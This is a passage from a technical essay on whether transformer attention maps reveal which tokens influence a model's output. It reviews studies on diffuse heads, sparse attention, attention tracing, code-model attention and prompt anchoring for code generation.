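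Shan and colleagues then switched off these heads, 32 in Qwen and 6 in Gemma. Qwen's counts changed by 54.5% of the true number and Gemma's by 24.7%. Switching off random heads in the same layers changed the counts by only 4.0% and 6.0%, so the spread-out attention clearly affected the counts here. The 80% isn't typical of heads in general, though, because the researchers had selected these heads partly for the breadth of their attention.

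The models weren't good at counting this way. In texts of 1,000 tokens, median accuracy across twelve groups of models fell from 100% with three records to 30% with ten and 0% with twenty. Accuracy was much better when the models could reason in writing first. When they did, they listed the records, and some heads concentrated on one record after another. The right count still depended on every record, but the attention map for each step was focused. How diffuse attention looks can therefore depend on how much of the work the model does in a single step.

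All of these causes can occur together, but each has its own test:

| Cause of a flat map | Observation that would identify it | Where the influence lies |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging over focused heads | Each head has low entropy on its own | With the tokens read by the heads that affect the output |
| A head that averages the text | Making its weights exactly equal hardly changes what it writes | Usually spread out, unless a few value vectors dominate |
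| Positions that mix tokens | Replacing one token changes the vectors at many of the positions the head reads | Possibly with that one token |
| Softmax spreading | The top weights fall when unrelated text is added and recover when the scores are scaled up | With the top tokens at first, then increasingly with the rest |
| Real dependence on many tokens | Replacing larger random groups changes the output more, and no single token stands out | Spread out |

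The programmer could run the last test without access to the model's internals. The other tests require at least the attention weights, and most also require changing those weights or reading the vectors.

### Does sparser attention make influence easier to read?

Another approach is to train models whose attention is less spread out. In *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021) tested whether this helps people identify the influential words. They trained recurrent networks and small transformers on three of the datasets that Jain and Wallace had used, with either softmax or sparsemax, which often produces weights of exactly zero. For scores of 1.2, 0.8 and 0.1, softmax gives weights of about 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17, while sparsemax gives 0.7, 0.3 and 0.

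They compared attention with the gradient for each input word and, separately, with the gradient for the internal vector that the attention weight applies to. The table shows the average Kendall's τ.

| Network and dataset | Words, softmax | Words, sparsemax | Vectors, softmax | Vectors, sparsemax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, IMDB | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.98 |
| Recurrent, newsgroup posts | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.98 |
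| Recurrent, SST | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| Transformer, IMDB | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Transformer, newsgroup posts | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| Transformer, SST | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.88 |

Sparse attention usually agreed better with the importance of the internal vectors, but not of the words. Agreement with word importance clearly improved in only one of the six cases and fell in four. When Meister and colleagues measured importance by deleting words instead of using gradients, switching to sparsemax changed the correlation by less than 0.1 in every case.

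The near-perfect agreement in the recurrent networks is largely expected. A vector with a weight of exactly zero adds nothing to the output, and small changes to it usually don't alter the weights either, so its gradient is almost automatically zero. Linking vectors to words is harder. Meister and colleagues measured how evenly the input words influenced each vector, on a scale from 0 for a single word to 1 for all words equally. The averages ranged from 0.46 to 0.93, so even when attention is sparse, a large weight on one vector can reflect the influence of many words.

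They also suggest that sparse attention may encourage a network to mix words more. Their own measurements don't support this, since average mixing was slightly lower with sparsemax in five of the six cases. It's safer to conclude that sparse attention didn't solve the problem in these networks than that it made the problem worse.

*On the Interpretability of Attention Networks* (Pandey, Vashisht and Ramaswamy, 2022) reports better results for sparsity on an artificial task. Each input has several segments, only one of which determines the label, and the researchers know which one. A scoring network gives each segment a weight, and a classifier receives only the weighted average. Training methods designed to encourage sparsity made the weights more likely to identify that segment.

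The two results are compatible because Pandey and colleagues' model doesn't mix the segments before it weights them, so a large weight on a segment applies only to that segment. Sparse attention helps explain an output when each vector represents one part of the input, which is rarely true above the first layer of a language model.

Pandey and colleagues also constructed a case much like the example of 100 tokens in which only one determines the output. Each input had nine segments, and the classifier was powerful enough to recover the label even if every segment had a weight of exactly 1/9. In training, it learned to do so before the scoring network had learned which segment to weight most heavily. The model was accurate, but for three of the six classes it tended to give an irrelevant segment more weight than the one that determined the label. Training for accuracy alone put little pressure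 on the scoring network to improve.

### Retraining language models to use fewer links

Making attention sparse in every layer might work better than doing so in one, because vectors can't mix many tokens if few tokens exchange information anywhere in the model. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, did this to existing language models. They gave every link between two positions a gate that is either open or closed:

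oᵢ = Σⱼ gᵢⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ

The weights aᵢⱼ still come from the softmax. The gate gᵢⱼ is 1 with a probability that depends on the query and key, and 0 otherwise. A closed gate blocks the link completely, whereas a penalty on ordinary softmax weights would only make them small. The head also doesn't rescale the remaining weights to add up to 1, so it can write nothing by closing all its gates. This removes much of the need for an attention sink. In the retrained GPT-2, attention to the first token fell to about zero in layer 5 and above.

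Training minimizes the expected number of open gates under the constraint that the model's prediction loss stays below a target. A multiplier automatically shifts the emphasis toward closing gates when the loss is below the target and toward prediction when it is above.

The retrained GPT-2 kept 0.22% of its links and OLMo-7B, a larger model, kept 0.44%. Draye and colleagues set target losses of 3.50 for GPT-2 and 2.29 for OLMo, compared with original losses of 3.48 and 2.25. Those targets correspond to perplexities about 2% and 4% higher than the originals, and both models ended up within 0.01 of their target losses. In a text of 64 tokens, the length used for GPT-2, a head would have fewer than ten open links on average, so most positions in most heads would attend to no tokens.

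They then looked for the smallest set of components that could account for 90% of a model's preference for the right answer. In a task where GPT-2 had to continue a repeated string of letters, the set shrank from 61 heads to 9 after retraining. In these nine heads, each token attended to one earlier position at a fixed distance. Across their other tasks, the retrained models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer links. In one of these tasks, which resembles code completion, OLMo had to write the name of a function's argument in the function's documentation.

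Two-digit addition is the clearest example. Draye and colleagues trained two small transformers with four layers and one head per layer, and penalized open links in one of them. Both learned to add correctly. The ordinary model spread its attention over the whole input. In the sparse model, each digit of the answer attended to the two digits above it in the first layer and, if there was a carry, to the carry in the second. For 47 + 25, the last digit of the answer depends only on the 7 and the 5, yet a map of the ordinary model would show information moving everywhere. Attention can therefore be spread out even when solving the task correctly requires only a few tokens at each step.

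### Was the original attention idle?

Draye and colleagues suggest that much of the computation in ordinary attention is redundant. If that means that another model could work without it, they have shown this for the tasks and text lengths they tested. But the diffuse attention in the original model may still have influenced its output.

Draye and colleagues' own results suggest that retraining changed how the models work. They report that keeping only the top few links of each position in a model that hasn't been retrained breaks its performance. When they compared the original and sparse versions of GPT-2 on two tasks, the most important heads overlapped by about 40 to 50%. The open links in the sparse model overlapped with the strongest links in the original by only 5 to 10%, compared with 2 to 5% for randomly matched heads. They say that the sparse model isn't just a pruned version of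 the original. Its maps therefore can't explain what the original model did, although someone who deploys the sparse model can use them to study it.

To test whether diffuse attention affects a model's output, researchers have to remove it from the original model without further training. Oskin comes close to this with Llama-3.1-8B. Given a text of 128,000 tokens, the unmodified model attended to only about 25,000 positions at a time, drawn from the most recent text and from sentences that shared unusual words with the request. It scored 70.8 on RULER, a set of thirteen long-context tasks, compared with 69.9 for normal attention. It scored 14.8 when it attended only to recent text. *Token Sparse Attention* (2026) likewise reports little loss of accuracy when a model filters out tokens before computing attention.

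Much of the attention to distant text therefore seems unnecessary on these benchmarks, as long as the right passages remain. But the benefit varied by model. Mistral-7B's score on RULER at 32,000 tokens fell from 75.5 to 67.8, and its score on two-step questions fell from 91 to 66. An average over thirteen tasks could also hide a loss on tasks that combine evidence from all over the text. The result provides little evidence about a completion that follows the naming style of 40 functions.

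Oskin also found direct evidence that flat attention has an effect. In two layers of Mistral-7B, spreading a head's sink weight evenly over the last 64 tokens did more harm than switching the head off. An idle head in this model is therefore more likely to attend to a sink than to spread its attention over the text. A head that spreads most of its weight over ordinary tokens is probably adding something to the residual stream, whether or not that helps the answer.

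### One link through many heads

Influence can also be spread over heads rather than tokens. Researchers at Anthropic trace influence by breaking the residual stream into features, which are directions that respond to recognizable things such as a first name or the idea of smallness. They draw a graph whose links show how much one feature affects another. If two linked features are at different token positions, the effect has to pass through attention heads.

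Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, calculate how much each head contributes. In simplified form:

contribution of head h = attention weight × how strongly h turns the source feature into the target feature

This is like multiplying an attention weight by the length of the value vector, but it counts only the part of the vector that matters for one feature.

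Kamath and colleagues also explain why a head attends where it does. Before the softmax, an attention score is a product of the vectors at two positions. If each vector is a sum of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features:

score = Σₐ Σᵦ fₐ M gᵦ + terms for what the features leave out

Here fₐ are the features at the reading position, gᵦ are the features at the position it reads from, and M combines the head's query and key matrices. In one example, Claude 3.5 Haiku is given a short text about Aunt Sally that ends with "Aunt", and it adds "Sally". In the heads that link the two words, attention to "Sally" depends partly on a feature for names of aunts and uncles. When Kamath and colleagues removed that feature from the keys, the model predicted generic names for aunts instead.

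They had to do this in about 3 to 10% of heads. When they froze the other heads' attention patterns, fewer than half as many heads were enough. They suspect that when one head stops attending to "Sally", a head in a later layer starts to, much like the backup heads that Heimersheim and Nanda describe.

A model's answer sometimes depends on which heads attend to a token, rather than on the total attention the token gets. When Haiku checks whether a banana is yellow, one group of heads attends from the colour to "banana" if the two match, and another group does so if they don't. Kamath and colleagues replaced the "yellow" features in these heads' input with "red" ones, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". Attention moved from one group to the other, so a map averaged over heads might look much the same in both cases.

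Draye and colleagues counted the heads behind one such link in GPT-2. In a sentence asking for the opposite of "large", features for "large" push the model towards "small". Accounting for 80% of this effect took more than forty of the model's 144 heads, compared with five in the sparse version. Over ten graphs, explaining 90% of a link took 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions in the sparse model. Computing a graph for the sparse model took minutes instead of hours.

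If forty heads also carried the link from `apply_discount` to its completion, each might contribute too little to notice. AT2's fixed coefficients would then help only if the same heads were useful for every token. The Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's series of interpretability papers, describes a more flexible approach called multitoken transcoders. These learn a separate combination of heads for each feature, so each kind of information has its own attention pattern.

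These methods also have gaps. The features don't capture everything in the residual stream, and in one of Kamath and colleagues' examples the missing part hid where an important feature came from. Their score also explains why a head attends to one position but not why it gives less weight to the others, which matters because all positions compete in the softmax. Kamath and colleagues also don't expect a head's role in one prompt to be its only role. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) therefore offers a tool for investigating individual heads by viewing how they behave over many texts.

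## What attention maps of code models show

Many parts of a file can constrain a single token of code. Suppose a model completes a line with `apply_discount(subtotal, rate)`. The function's definition, forty lines up, determines how many arguments it takes and in what order. An assignment elsewhere shows that `rate` holds a number, not a string. A variable called `rate` inside another function would be out of scope, and indentation determines which function the new line belongs to. Other calls in the file show whether the programmer usually writes `rate` or `rate=rate`.

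Some of this evidence is in one place and some is repeated throughout the file, so a faithful map of one completion might need to show a few dark tokens and a hundred faint ones. Whether the faint ones are visible depends on which layer the map covers, how it combines the heads, and the smallest weight it displays.

Most of the studies below date from before 2025 and cover small models, some of which classify code rather than write it. They show how easily the way attention is displayed can create or hide a pattern, but they are not a guide to current systems.

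### Which weights count as links?

In 2022, Wan and colleagues tested whether attention in CodeBERT, a relative of BERT trained on code and its documentation, follows the syntax of a program. Syntax forms a tree, in which a function call, for example, is a node with its name and arguments below it. Wan and colleagues counted two tokens as related if they had the same parent in the tree, and counted an attention weight as a link only if it was above 0.3. Saad and Sharma (2023), in *Naturalness of Attention*, write the resulting measure as:

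agreement = Σ f(i, j) · 1[aᵢⱼ > 0.3] / Σ 1[aᵢⱼ > 0.3]

The function f(i, j) is 1 if tokens *i* and *j* are related and 0 if not, and the term in square brackets is 1 if the weight is above 0.3 and 0 otherwise. Both sums cover all pairs of tokens, so the result is the precision of the links, meaning the share of them that join related tokens. It doesn't fall when some related tokens aren't linked.

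Anand, Verma and colleagues (2024) found in *A Critical Study of What Code-LLMs (Do Not) Learn* that this cut-off discards more than 99.5% of attention weights. Here are invented figures for a function with 300 pairs of related tokens. Recall is the share of those pairs that the links include, and the F-score combines precision and recall.

| Cut-off | Links | Links between related tokens | Precision | Recall | F-score |
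|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10 | 9 | 90% | 3% | 6% |
| 0.05 | 150 | 105 | 70% | 35% | 47% |

With the higher cut-off, nearly every link is right, but the map misses 97% of the syntax. Anand and colleagues found the same combination of high precision and very low recall in real Python code. The heads with the best precision mostly just attended to the next token. This is an easy way to score well, because a token of code is always related to the next one unless a line ends between them.

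Anand and colleagues therefore looked for the cut-off with the best F-score, which was 0.05 for most heads, and compared the heads with the best F-score instead of the best precision. These changes reversed one of the earlier conclusions. Wan and colleagues had found that the last two layers matched the syntax best, but Anand and colleagues found that the match got worse in the deeper layers of CodeBERT and similar models.

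A cut-off of 0.05 is still too high for diffuse attention. Fewer than 2% of the weights pass it in the five models for which Anand and colleagues give figures, and the programmer's map would be blank because its darkest token has a weight of 0.02. The F-score shows only that weights below the cut-off don't help to match the syntax tree, and those weights could still affect the output.

Even at 0.05, recall was only 30 to 40% for syntax and about half for data flow, which links variables whose values depend on one another. Anand and colleagues conclude that the attention weights don't encode most of these relations. But their figures describe only the head with the best F-score in each layer. CodeBERT has 12 heads per layer, which together could cover many more of the relations.

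The clearest gap was between keywords and names. In one example, `if` attends to `is` in the condition that follows it but not to the variable `ignore`. Anand and colleagues argue that models with this gap can't work out which branch of a program will run, and that this could be a fundamental limitation of transformers. I don't think their results support this. Larger models and fine-tuned models didn't show more of these relations, even when they wrote better code. Anand and colleagues attribute this to memorization, but it could equally mean that the strong links in an attention map are a poor record of what a model uses. Transformers have since become far better at writing code, which favours the second explanation.

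The models' internal vectors also contained more information about syntax than the attention maps suggest. Anand and colleagues used the vectors of a keyword and a name from the last layer of CodeGen, the largest model they studied, to predict how far apart the two were in the syntax tree. The predictions were right 54 to 68% of the time, depending on the distance, compared with 20% for guessing among the five possible distances.

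### Syntax is not influence

A perfect match with the syntax tree wouldn't show what influenced the output either. A function call and the definition it refers to are usually in different branches of the tree. If a head attended to the definition of `apply_discount` while the model wrote the call, this measure would count the link as an error, but it would count a link from a closing bracket to its opening bracket as a success. Data-flow relations are closer to what the programmer wants to know, but they also describe the program rather than the model.

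*Beyond Self-learned Attention* (2024) reports that CodeBERT gives more weight to certain syntax tokens and statements when its predictions are correct. This is a correlation, and it may arise because easier inputs contain more of those tokens.

Findings differ on which tokens get the most attention. Sharma and Fard (2022), in *An Exploratory Study on Code Attention in BERT*, trained BERT on Java and found that it attended mainly to identifiers (the names of variables, functions and classes) and to separators such as semicolons. Saad and Sharma found that CodeBERT gave the most attention to the special tokens that mark the beginning and end of the text. The two models had different training data and objectives, so both findings could be right.

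Sharma and Fard interpret a higher weight to mean that a token matters more to the model's representation of the code. They tested a related idea on clone detection, which means deciding whether two pieces of code do the same thing. Using identifiers' vectors instead of the usual classification token's vector improved CodeBERT's F1 score by 21 to 24%, so the identifiers' vectors are evidently useful. But if Saad and Sharma are right, the classification token gets more attention than identifiers do in CodeBERT, so attention would have been a poor way to choose which vectors to use.

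Saad and Sharma also multiplied the weights by the length of the vectors, as Kobayashi and colleagues had done for BERT. After this correction, the special tokens contributed less than identifiers. In CodeBERT's second layer, the best head's agreement with Python syntax was 54.8% for the raw weights and 83.4% for the corrected ones. In the third layer, the raw weights did better, with 34% against 27.9%. The comparison may be slightly uneven because Saad and Sharma rescaled the corrected values to run from 0 to 1, so a fixed cut-off could keep a different number of links.

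### Do models and programmers pick the same words?

Another way to judge an attention map is to ask programmers which words they would highlight. Kou, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this in *Do Large Language Models Pay Similar Attention Like Human Programmers* for 1,138 short descriptions of Python tasks. Two programmers marked the words they considered essential for solving each task, on average seven out of about 30.

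Kou and colleagues compared these with the words that twelve scoring methods ranked highest for six models. They call all twelve "model attention", but only six use attention weights. Those six take the weights from the first layer, the last layer or all layers, either while the model reads the description or while it writes the code. Four others use gradients, and the last two change the description and measure the effect on the code.

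The table gives F1 scores for how well the five highest-scoring words agreed with the programmers' choices. It leaves out GPT-4, whose weights and gradients are not public. The attention and gradient scores come from the stage when the model writes code.

| Model | First-layer attention | Last-layer attention | Gradient × input | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen | 9.0% | 27.3% | 39.5% | 47.1% |
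| InCoder | 41.4% | 37.5% | 30.7% | 44.3% |
| PolyCoder | 38.1% | 28.9% | 33.6% | 45.0% |
| CodeParrot | 39.4% | 48.9% | 50.6% | 46.9% |
| GPT-J | 6.7% | 12.0% | 36.9% | 45.2% |

First-layer attention in CodeGen and GPT-J did worse than choosing five words at random, which would give an F1 of roughly 20%. A second measure of agreement was negative for both models. Their first-layer weights must have favoured words that the programmers had left unmarked, probably attention sinks and punctuation. But the first layer did better than the last in InCoder and PolyCoder, and last-layer attention did better than masking in CodeParrot. Any single rule about which layer to display would therefore fail for some of these models.

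The number of highlighted words matters just as much. With five words, masking matches the programmers' choices about five times as well as CodeGen's first-layer attention does. With 20 words, the scores are close, at 52.4% for masking and 48.2% for attention, because highlighting 20 out of 30 words covers most of the important ones whatever the method.

The masking method comes closest to measuring influence. It hides one word of the description at a time, replaces it with BERT's prediction, and measures how much the generated code changes. This may favour agreement with programmers. BERT can often predict words like "the" or "of" correctly, which leaves the description unchanged and gives those words a score of zero. Nouns and verbs are harder to predict, and programmers are more likely to have marked them. Changing the text doesn't guarantee agreement with programmers, though. SHAP, which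 deletes words and estimates their Shapley values, reached only 30.0% for CodeGen, barely above last-layer attention.

Agreement with programmers measures plausibility. The two programmers marked what they would need to solve the task, regardless of what any model did. If a model ignored the word "largest" and relied on the function's name, a faithful map would score badly, while one that wrongly highlighted "largest" would score well. GPT-4 solved 67% of the tasks, compared with 24% for CodeGen, but its F1 with masking was only 30.0%, the lowest of the six models. Kou and colleagues suggest that such large models may reason differently from programmers. GPT-4 may also have been better at working out the task from the remaining words, in which case replacing a single word would change little.

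They also used the masking scores to study 211 incorrect programs and considered 57 of them (27%) explainable. In one, the task was to match an "a" followed by zero or more "b"s. CodeGen's program required at least one "b", and no word in "followed by zero or more" had a high score. In 25 of the 57 cases, however, the key word had a high score and the program still got its meaning wrong, for example by computing factorials when the task asked for Bell numbers.

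An overlooked word might explain the remaining 32 errors. But Kou and colleagues examined only incorrect programs, and correct programs may have almost as many overlooked words, since CodeGen's ten highest-scoring words typically leave out about 30% of the words that programmers marked. The method also explained only 3 of GPT-4's 39 errors, so it is less promising for newer models.

Finally, 22 students rated how well ten words highlighted by SHAP, gradients or attention matched their own reading of eight tasks. On a scale from 1 to 7, SHAP scored 5.13, gradients 4.59 and attention 3.62. Over the full set of tasks, however, SHAP's top ten words for CodeGen matched the programmers' marks less well than the gradient method's did, with an F1 of 41.1% against 49.2%. The eight tasks may not be typical, but a method's plausibility evidently also depends on how researchers measure it. After seeing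 the highlights, 14 of the 22 students still expressed a lack of trust in the model.

### Where developers look

In *Follow-up Attention*, Paltenghi, Pandita and colleagues (2022) tracked the eyes of 25 developers over 92 sessions. During the sessions, the developers answered questions about unfamiliar code, such as what would happen if the program left out a certain function call. Three models answered the same questions.

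Paltenghi and colleagues compared the time developers spent looking at each character with the attention it received from three models. The rank correlation was 0.22 for CodeGen and 0.20 for InCoder, which were trained mainly on code, and 0.04 for GPT-J, which was trained mainly on ordinary text. InCoder's attention matched where developers looked more closely when both gave correct answers than when both were wrong, but this was not true of the other two models.

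They got better results when they tried to predict which line a developer would look at next. Their method, follow-up attention, compares neighbouring layers:

1. Add up the weights of all heads in each layer.
2. For each token, list how much attention every later token gives it.
3. Compare one token's list in one layer with another token's list in the next layer, using cosine similarity, which is 1 if the lists have the same proportions.
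4. Add up the similarities over all pairs of neighbouring layers, then combine the tokens of each line.

If three later tokens attend to `rate` with weights of 0.3, 0 and 0.1 in one layer, and to `price` with weights of 0.6, 0 and 0.2 in the next, the similarity is 1. It would still be 1 if all the weights were a hundred times smaller, so the method can detect a connection between two tokens even when both receive very little attention.

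For CodeGen, the three lines this method ranked highest overlapped by 47% with the three a developer was most likely to look at next, while the overlap between two developers was 42.3%. By rank correlation, though, developers agreed more with each other (0.56) than with the model (0.49).

This is good evidence that attention weights could help an editor suggest where to look next, but it is not evidence about how CodeGen arrived at its answers. Only 39.3% of those answers were even partly correct, compared with almost 70% for the developers. Early layers predicted eye movements best, and Paltenghi and colleagues suggest that the token vectors might contain much of the useful information before any attention takes place. The method may therefore mostly detect which lines are related, which a developer would notice too.

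### What TokenScope's attention mass measures

TokenScope presents attention as influence more directly, through its attention mass. Esmaeili and Fard calculate it for each head as follows:

attention mass of token i = (1 / (N − 1)) Σⱼ aⱼᵢ, with the sum over all later tokens j

*N* is the number of tokens. The formula divides by *N* − 1 for every token, although later tokens have fewer tokens after them. Suppose a model writes 101 tokens, and every token gets a weight of 0.01 from each token that follows it. The first token's mass is 100 × 0.01 / 100 = 0.01. A token with ten tokens after it has a mass of 10 × 0.01 / 100 = 0.001. The first token appears ten times as influential as the later one solely because of its position. Paltenghi and colleagues avoid this problem by averaging each token's weights over only the tokens that could have attended to it.

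The settings shown in the TokenScope paper also restrict the display to the last layer and the ten tokens with the most attention. The last layer is a risky choice because each position there already mixes information from many tokens. Showing only ten tokens makes any pattern look focused. If a head spread its weight evenly over 1,000 tokens, the list would still show ten, even though they held only 1% of the weight in total.

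TokenScope's other features are better suited to studying influence. A user can replace any token the model has written, for instance `return` with `print`, and have the model continue from there. The tool keeps both versions and records the probability of each token, so a user could check whether replacing tokens with a high attention mass changes more of what follows. Esmaeili and Fard don't report such a test. The replacement feature covers only generated tokens, so a programmer would have to edit her prompt to test the code she wrote herself.

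### Finding the vulnerable line

Some security tools use attention to locate faults. LineVul (Fu and Tantithamthavorn, 2022) is a version of CodeBERT trained to detect vulnerable functions. It uses its first-layer attention weights to indicate which lines are vulnerable. A developer would naturally read the highlighted lines as the reason for the warning.

Pintore, Piras and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Line-level Localization Ability of Learning-based Code Vulnerability Detection Models*, tested this on C and C++ functions whose vulnerable lines are known. They added up the scores of all the tokens in each line, which gives long lines an advantage, and rescaled the totals to between 0 and 1. Then they measured the overlap with the vulnerable lines:

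overlap = Σ min(rₗ, gₗ) / Σ max(rₗ, gₗ)

Here rₗ is the score of line *l*, and gₗ is 1 if the line is vulnerable and 0 if not. The table shows LineVul's results after training on two datasets. The test functions all came from the first, BigVul.

| Training data | Detection F1 | First-layer attention | Last-layer attention | AttnLRP | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 0.91 | 0.121 | 0.099 | 0.085 | 0.096 |
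| Devign | 0.11 | 0.128 | 0.091 | 0.116 | 0.112 |

Pintore and colleagues conclude that lines without a vulnerability drive most of the correct warnings, but their overlap measure gives very low values when scores are spread out. Suppose a function has 50 lines, and the one vulnerable line scores 1 while the others score 0.3. A developer who checked the highest-scoring line first would find the vulnerability immediately, yet the overlap is only 1 / (1 + 49 × 0.3), or about 0.06. About 40% of the vulnerable functions were also too long for the models, so the vulnerable line may sometimes have been cut off.

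LineVul trained on Devign had a much lower F1 than the version that scored 0.91, but its first-layer attention overlapped with the vulnerable lines just as much. Its F1 was hardly better than the roughly 0.10 that a detector would get by flagging every function, since only about 5% of the test functions are vulnerable. First-layer attention to the vulnerable lines therefore seems to have little to do with the ability to recognize vulnerable functions.

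A low overlap may mean that the map is unfaithful, or that it faithfully shows the detector relying on the wrong lines. In one function, the vulnerability was a call to `strcpy`, which can copy more text than the available memory holds. A CodeBERT detector trained on Devign correctly flagged the function, but its first-layer attention gave more weight to other lines, including a call to `memcpy`. Among Devign's vulnerable functions, `memcpy` appears 766 times and `strcpy` only 36 times, so the detector may have learned to treat `memcpy` as a sign of vulnerability. If so, the map would help explain why the detector flagged the function, even though it doesn't locate the vulnerability. Replacing the `memcpy` call and rerunning the detector would help test this explanation.

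Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Fidelity*, scored ten explanation methods for vulnerability detectors separately on fidelity to the detector and on how many of the vulnerable lines they covered. All ten were poor at identifying the vulnerable lines.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *If LLMs Would Just Look*, started from the hypothesis that vulnerable lines attract more attention because they have more influence on the output. Their first example went against it. They inserted a vulnerability at line 70 of a program and asked a language model to find it. Line 70 received little attention, and the model wrongly named lines 18, 82 and 92, which had received more attention than the other lines. This match between attention and the model's answer slightly supports attention as an explanation, though it doesn't show that the attention caused the answer.

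Li and colleagues then told the model to pay attention to one line at a time and recorded how its attention changed. The change was larger when the line was vulnerable. They trained a separate classifier to recognize these changes, and its F1 score for locating vulnerabilities was up to 5.3 times that of other methods that use language models. As with AT2, the attention weights contain useful information, but extracting it requires training on known cases. The method also needs one run for each line, about as many as deleting the lines one by one.

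The more recent *X-LocVul* (Le and Huynh, 2026) finds the vulnerable line without using attention. One model detects vulnerable functions and another writes out the suspect line. In 90.83% of cases, the generated line didn't exactly match any line in the function, so Le and Huynh replaced it with the most similar real one. The result was the right line 83.79% of the time. They stress that this step guarantees that the line exists, not that it is vulnerable. Because a separate model generates the line, even a correct one doesn't show why the detector flagged the function.

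## Does attention drive the code a model writes?

Comparing attention with syntax, eye movements or known bugs can't show whether attention affects the code a model writes. Tian and Zhang (2025) argue in *Selective Prompt Anchoring for Code Generation* that code models attend less to the prompt as they write, and that this causes errors. If they are right, an attention map of a faulty program would help explain what went wrong.

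### Attention to the prompt falls as the code grows

Tian and Zhang combined the weights of all heads in the last layer and calculated the prompt's share:

prompt share = attention to prompt / (attention to prompt + attention to the code so far)

In five code models, this share fell as the models wrote more code, up to 400 tokens. A measure based on gradients showed a similar decline.

Some decline in the prompt's share of attention is inevitable as the model writes code, because the share starts at 100%, when the prompt is the only text. If a head spread its attention evenly over a prompt of 150 tokens and 400 tokens of code, the prompt's share would be 150/550, or 27%. The share would have to fall faster than this to suggest that the model was making too little use of the prompt.

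Attention weights in the last layer are also questionable evidence, because the vector at a code token there may already contain information from the prompt. A model that attends to that token may therefore still be using the prompt.

To link the decline to errors, Tian and Zhang compared the average length of programs that passed their tests with that of programs that failed on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming tasks. They give no unit for these lengths.

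| Difficulty | Passed | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 294 | 418 |
| Medium | 475 | 664 |
| Hard | 400 | 784 |
| All tasks | 390 | 622 |

Harder tasks tend to need longer programs, which could explain the overall difference. Splitting the tasks into three difficulty levels only partly controls for this, since one hard task may need ten lines and another sixty. A model that can't solve a task may also write a long, muddled program, in which case the failure would explain the length rather than the other way around. Comparing right and wrong attempts at the same task would be more convincing.

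### Amplifying the prompt

Tian and Zhang's remedy, Selective Prompt Anchoring, runs the model twice for every new token. One run uses the normal input. The other replaces the task description, or another chosen part of the prompt, with placeholder tokens that have almost no meaning. The method then combines the two raw scores for each possible next token:

new score = ω × score with the text + (1 − ω) × score without it

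With ω = 1, nothing changes. A larger ω exaggerates whatever difference the text makes.

Suppose a model is writing code to count uppercase vowels and is about to list them. With the task description, `"AEIOU"` scores 2.0 and `"aeiou"` scores 2.2, so the model would wrongly choose the lowercase string. Without the description, they score 1.0 and 2.1. If ω is 1.25, the new scores are 2.25 and 2.225, so the model would choose `"AEIOU"` by a small margin. In one of Tian and Zhang's examples, CodeLlama's code for a similar task left out the uppercase requirement, and the method corrected it.

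Across the six models and six benchmarks tested, the largest gain was on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python tasks, where the score of DeepSeek-Coder with 6.7 billion parameters rose from 75.6% to 88.5%. The unmodified 33-billion-parameter version scored 81.7%. On LiveCodeBench, the smaller model's score rose from 7.8% to 10.8%.

In these results, however, the method rewrites only programs that have failed a test, so it never changes a correct program and can't lower the score. When Tian and Zhang applied the method to every task, the smaller DeepSeek-Coder reached 83.2% on HumanEval, a gain of 7.6 points instead of 12.9. The difference suggests that the method breaks about two correct programs for every five it repairs. The smaller gain is still substantial, and it is the better estimate of what the method does when no test shows which programs need rewriting.

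The method also leaves the model's attention unchanged. Tian and Zhang say that it simulates attention steering, because editing attention directly is fragile. It amplifies the difference between the model's scores with and without the prompt text, which measures the text's influence by removing it. Their results therefore show that models write better code when the prompt has more influence. The prompt might have had too little influence because attention to it faded, but the model might also have given the word "uppercase" too little weight from the start. If the prompt had lost all its influence late in a program, the scores with and without it would be the same there, and the method would have nothing to amplify.

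A comparison with PASTA, an earlier method that does change the attention of selected heads, comes closer to testing attention itself. On the three models PASTA supports, it raised HumanEval scores by 1.2 points on average, while Selective Prompt Anchoring raised them by 7.3. PASTA may have changed the wrong heads, so this doesn't refute the claim about attention. But the evidence that more attention to the prompt would fix the errors is much weaker than the evidence that more influence from the prompt would.

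Tian and Zhang also found that their method helped most with long prompts, adding 11.7 points for the longest third of HumanEval prompts and 1.1 for the shortest. They think this is because attention to longer prompts fades more. By their formula, though, a longer prompt should keep a larger share of attention. If attention were spread evenly, a 300-token prompt would still get 43% of it after 400 tokens of code, compared with 27% for a 150-token prompt. The models also solved fewer of the tasks with long prompts without the method (30.8%, against 74.3% for short ones), so the long prompts had more errors to fix.

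Results on other kinds of tasks fit their account better. The method raised a Llama 3.1 model's HumanEval score by 9.8 points but did not improve its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test. Multiple-choice answers are too short for attention to the prompt to fade.

They also tried amplifying only the words that programmers had marked as essential in the study by Kou and colleagues. This improved HumanEval scores by an average of 3.7 points, compared with 5.5 when they amplified the whole description. Evidently, words in the prompt that a person wouldn't highlight also have a useful influence.

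### The prompt also acts through earlier code

Even if a model attends less and less to the prompt, the prompt can still determine what it writes. Suppose the programmer's prompt is "Members get 10% off. Return the order total." The model writes three lines, and an attribution method gives these scores for what each line directly depends on:

| Line | "Members get 10% off" | "Return the order total" | Line 1 | Line 2 |
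|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. `rate = 0.1 if member else 0` | 0.90 | 0.10 | – | – |
| 2. `discount = subtotal * rate` | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 | – |
| 3. `return subtotal - discount` | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.80 |

The prompt's direct share of attention falls from 1 to 0.2 and then to 0.15, but the model subtracts a discount in line 3 only because the prompt included that instruction.

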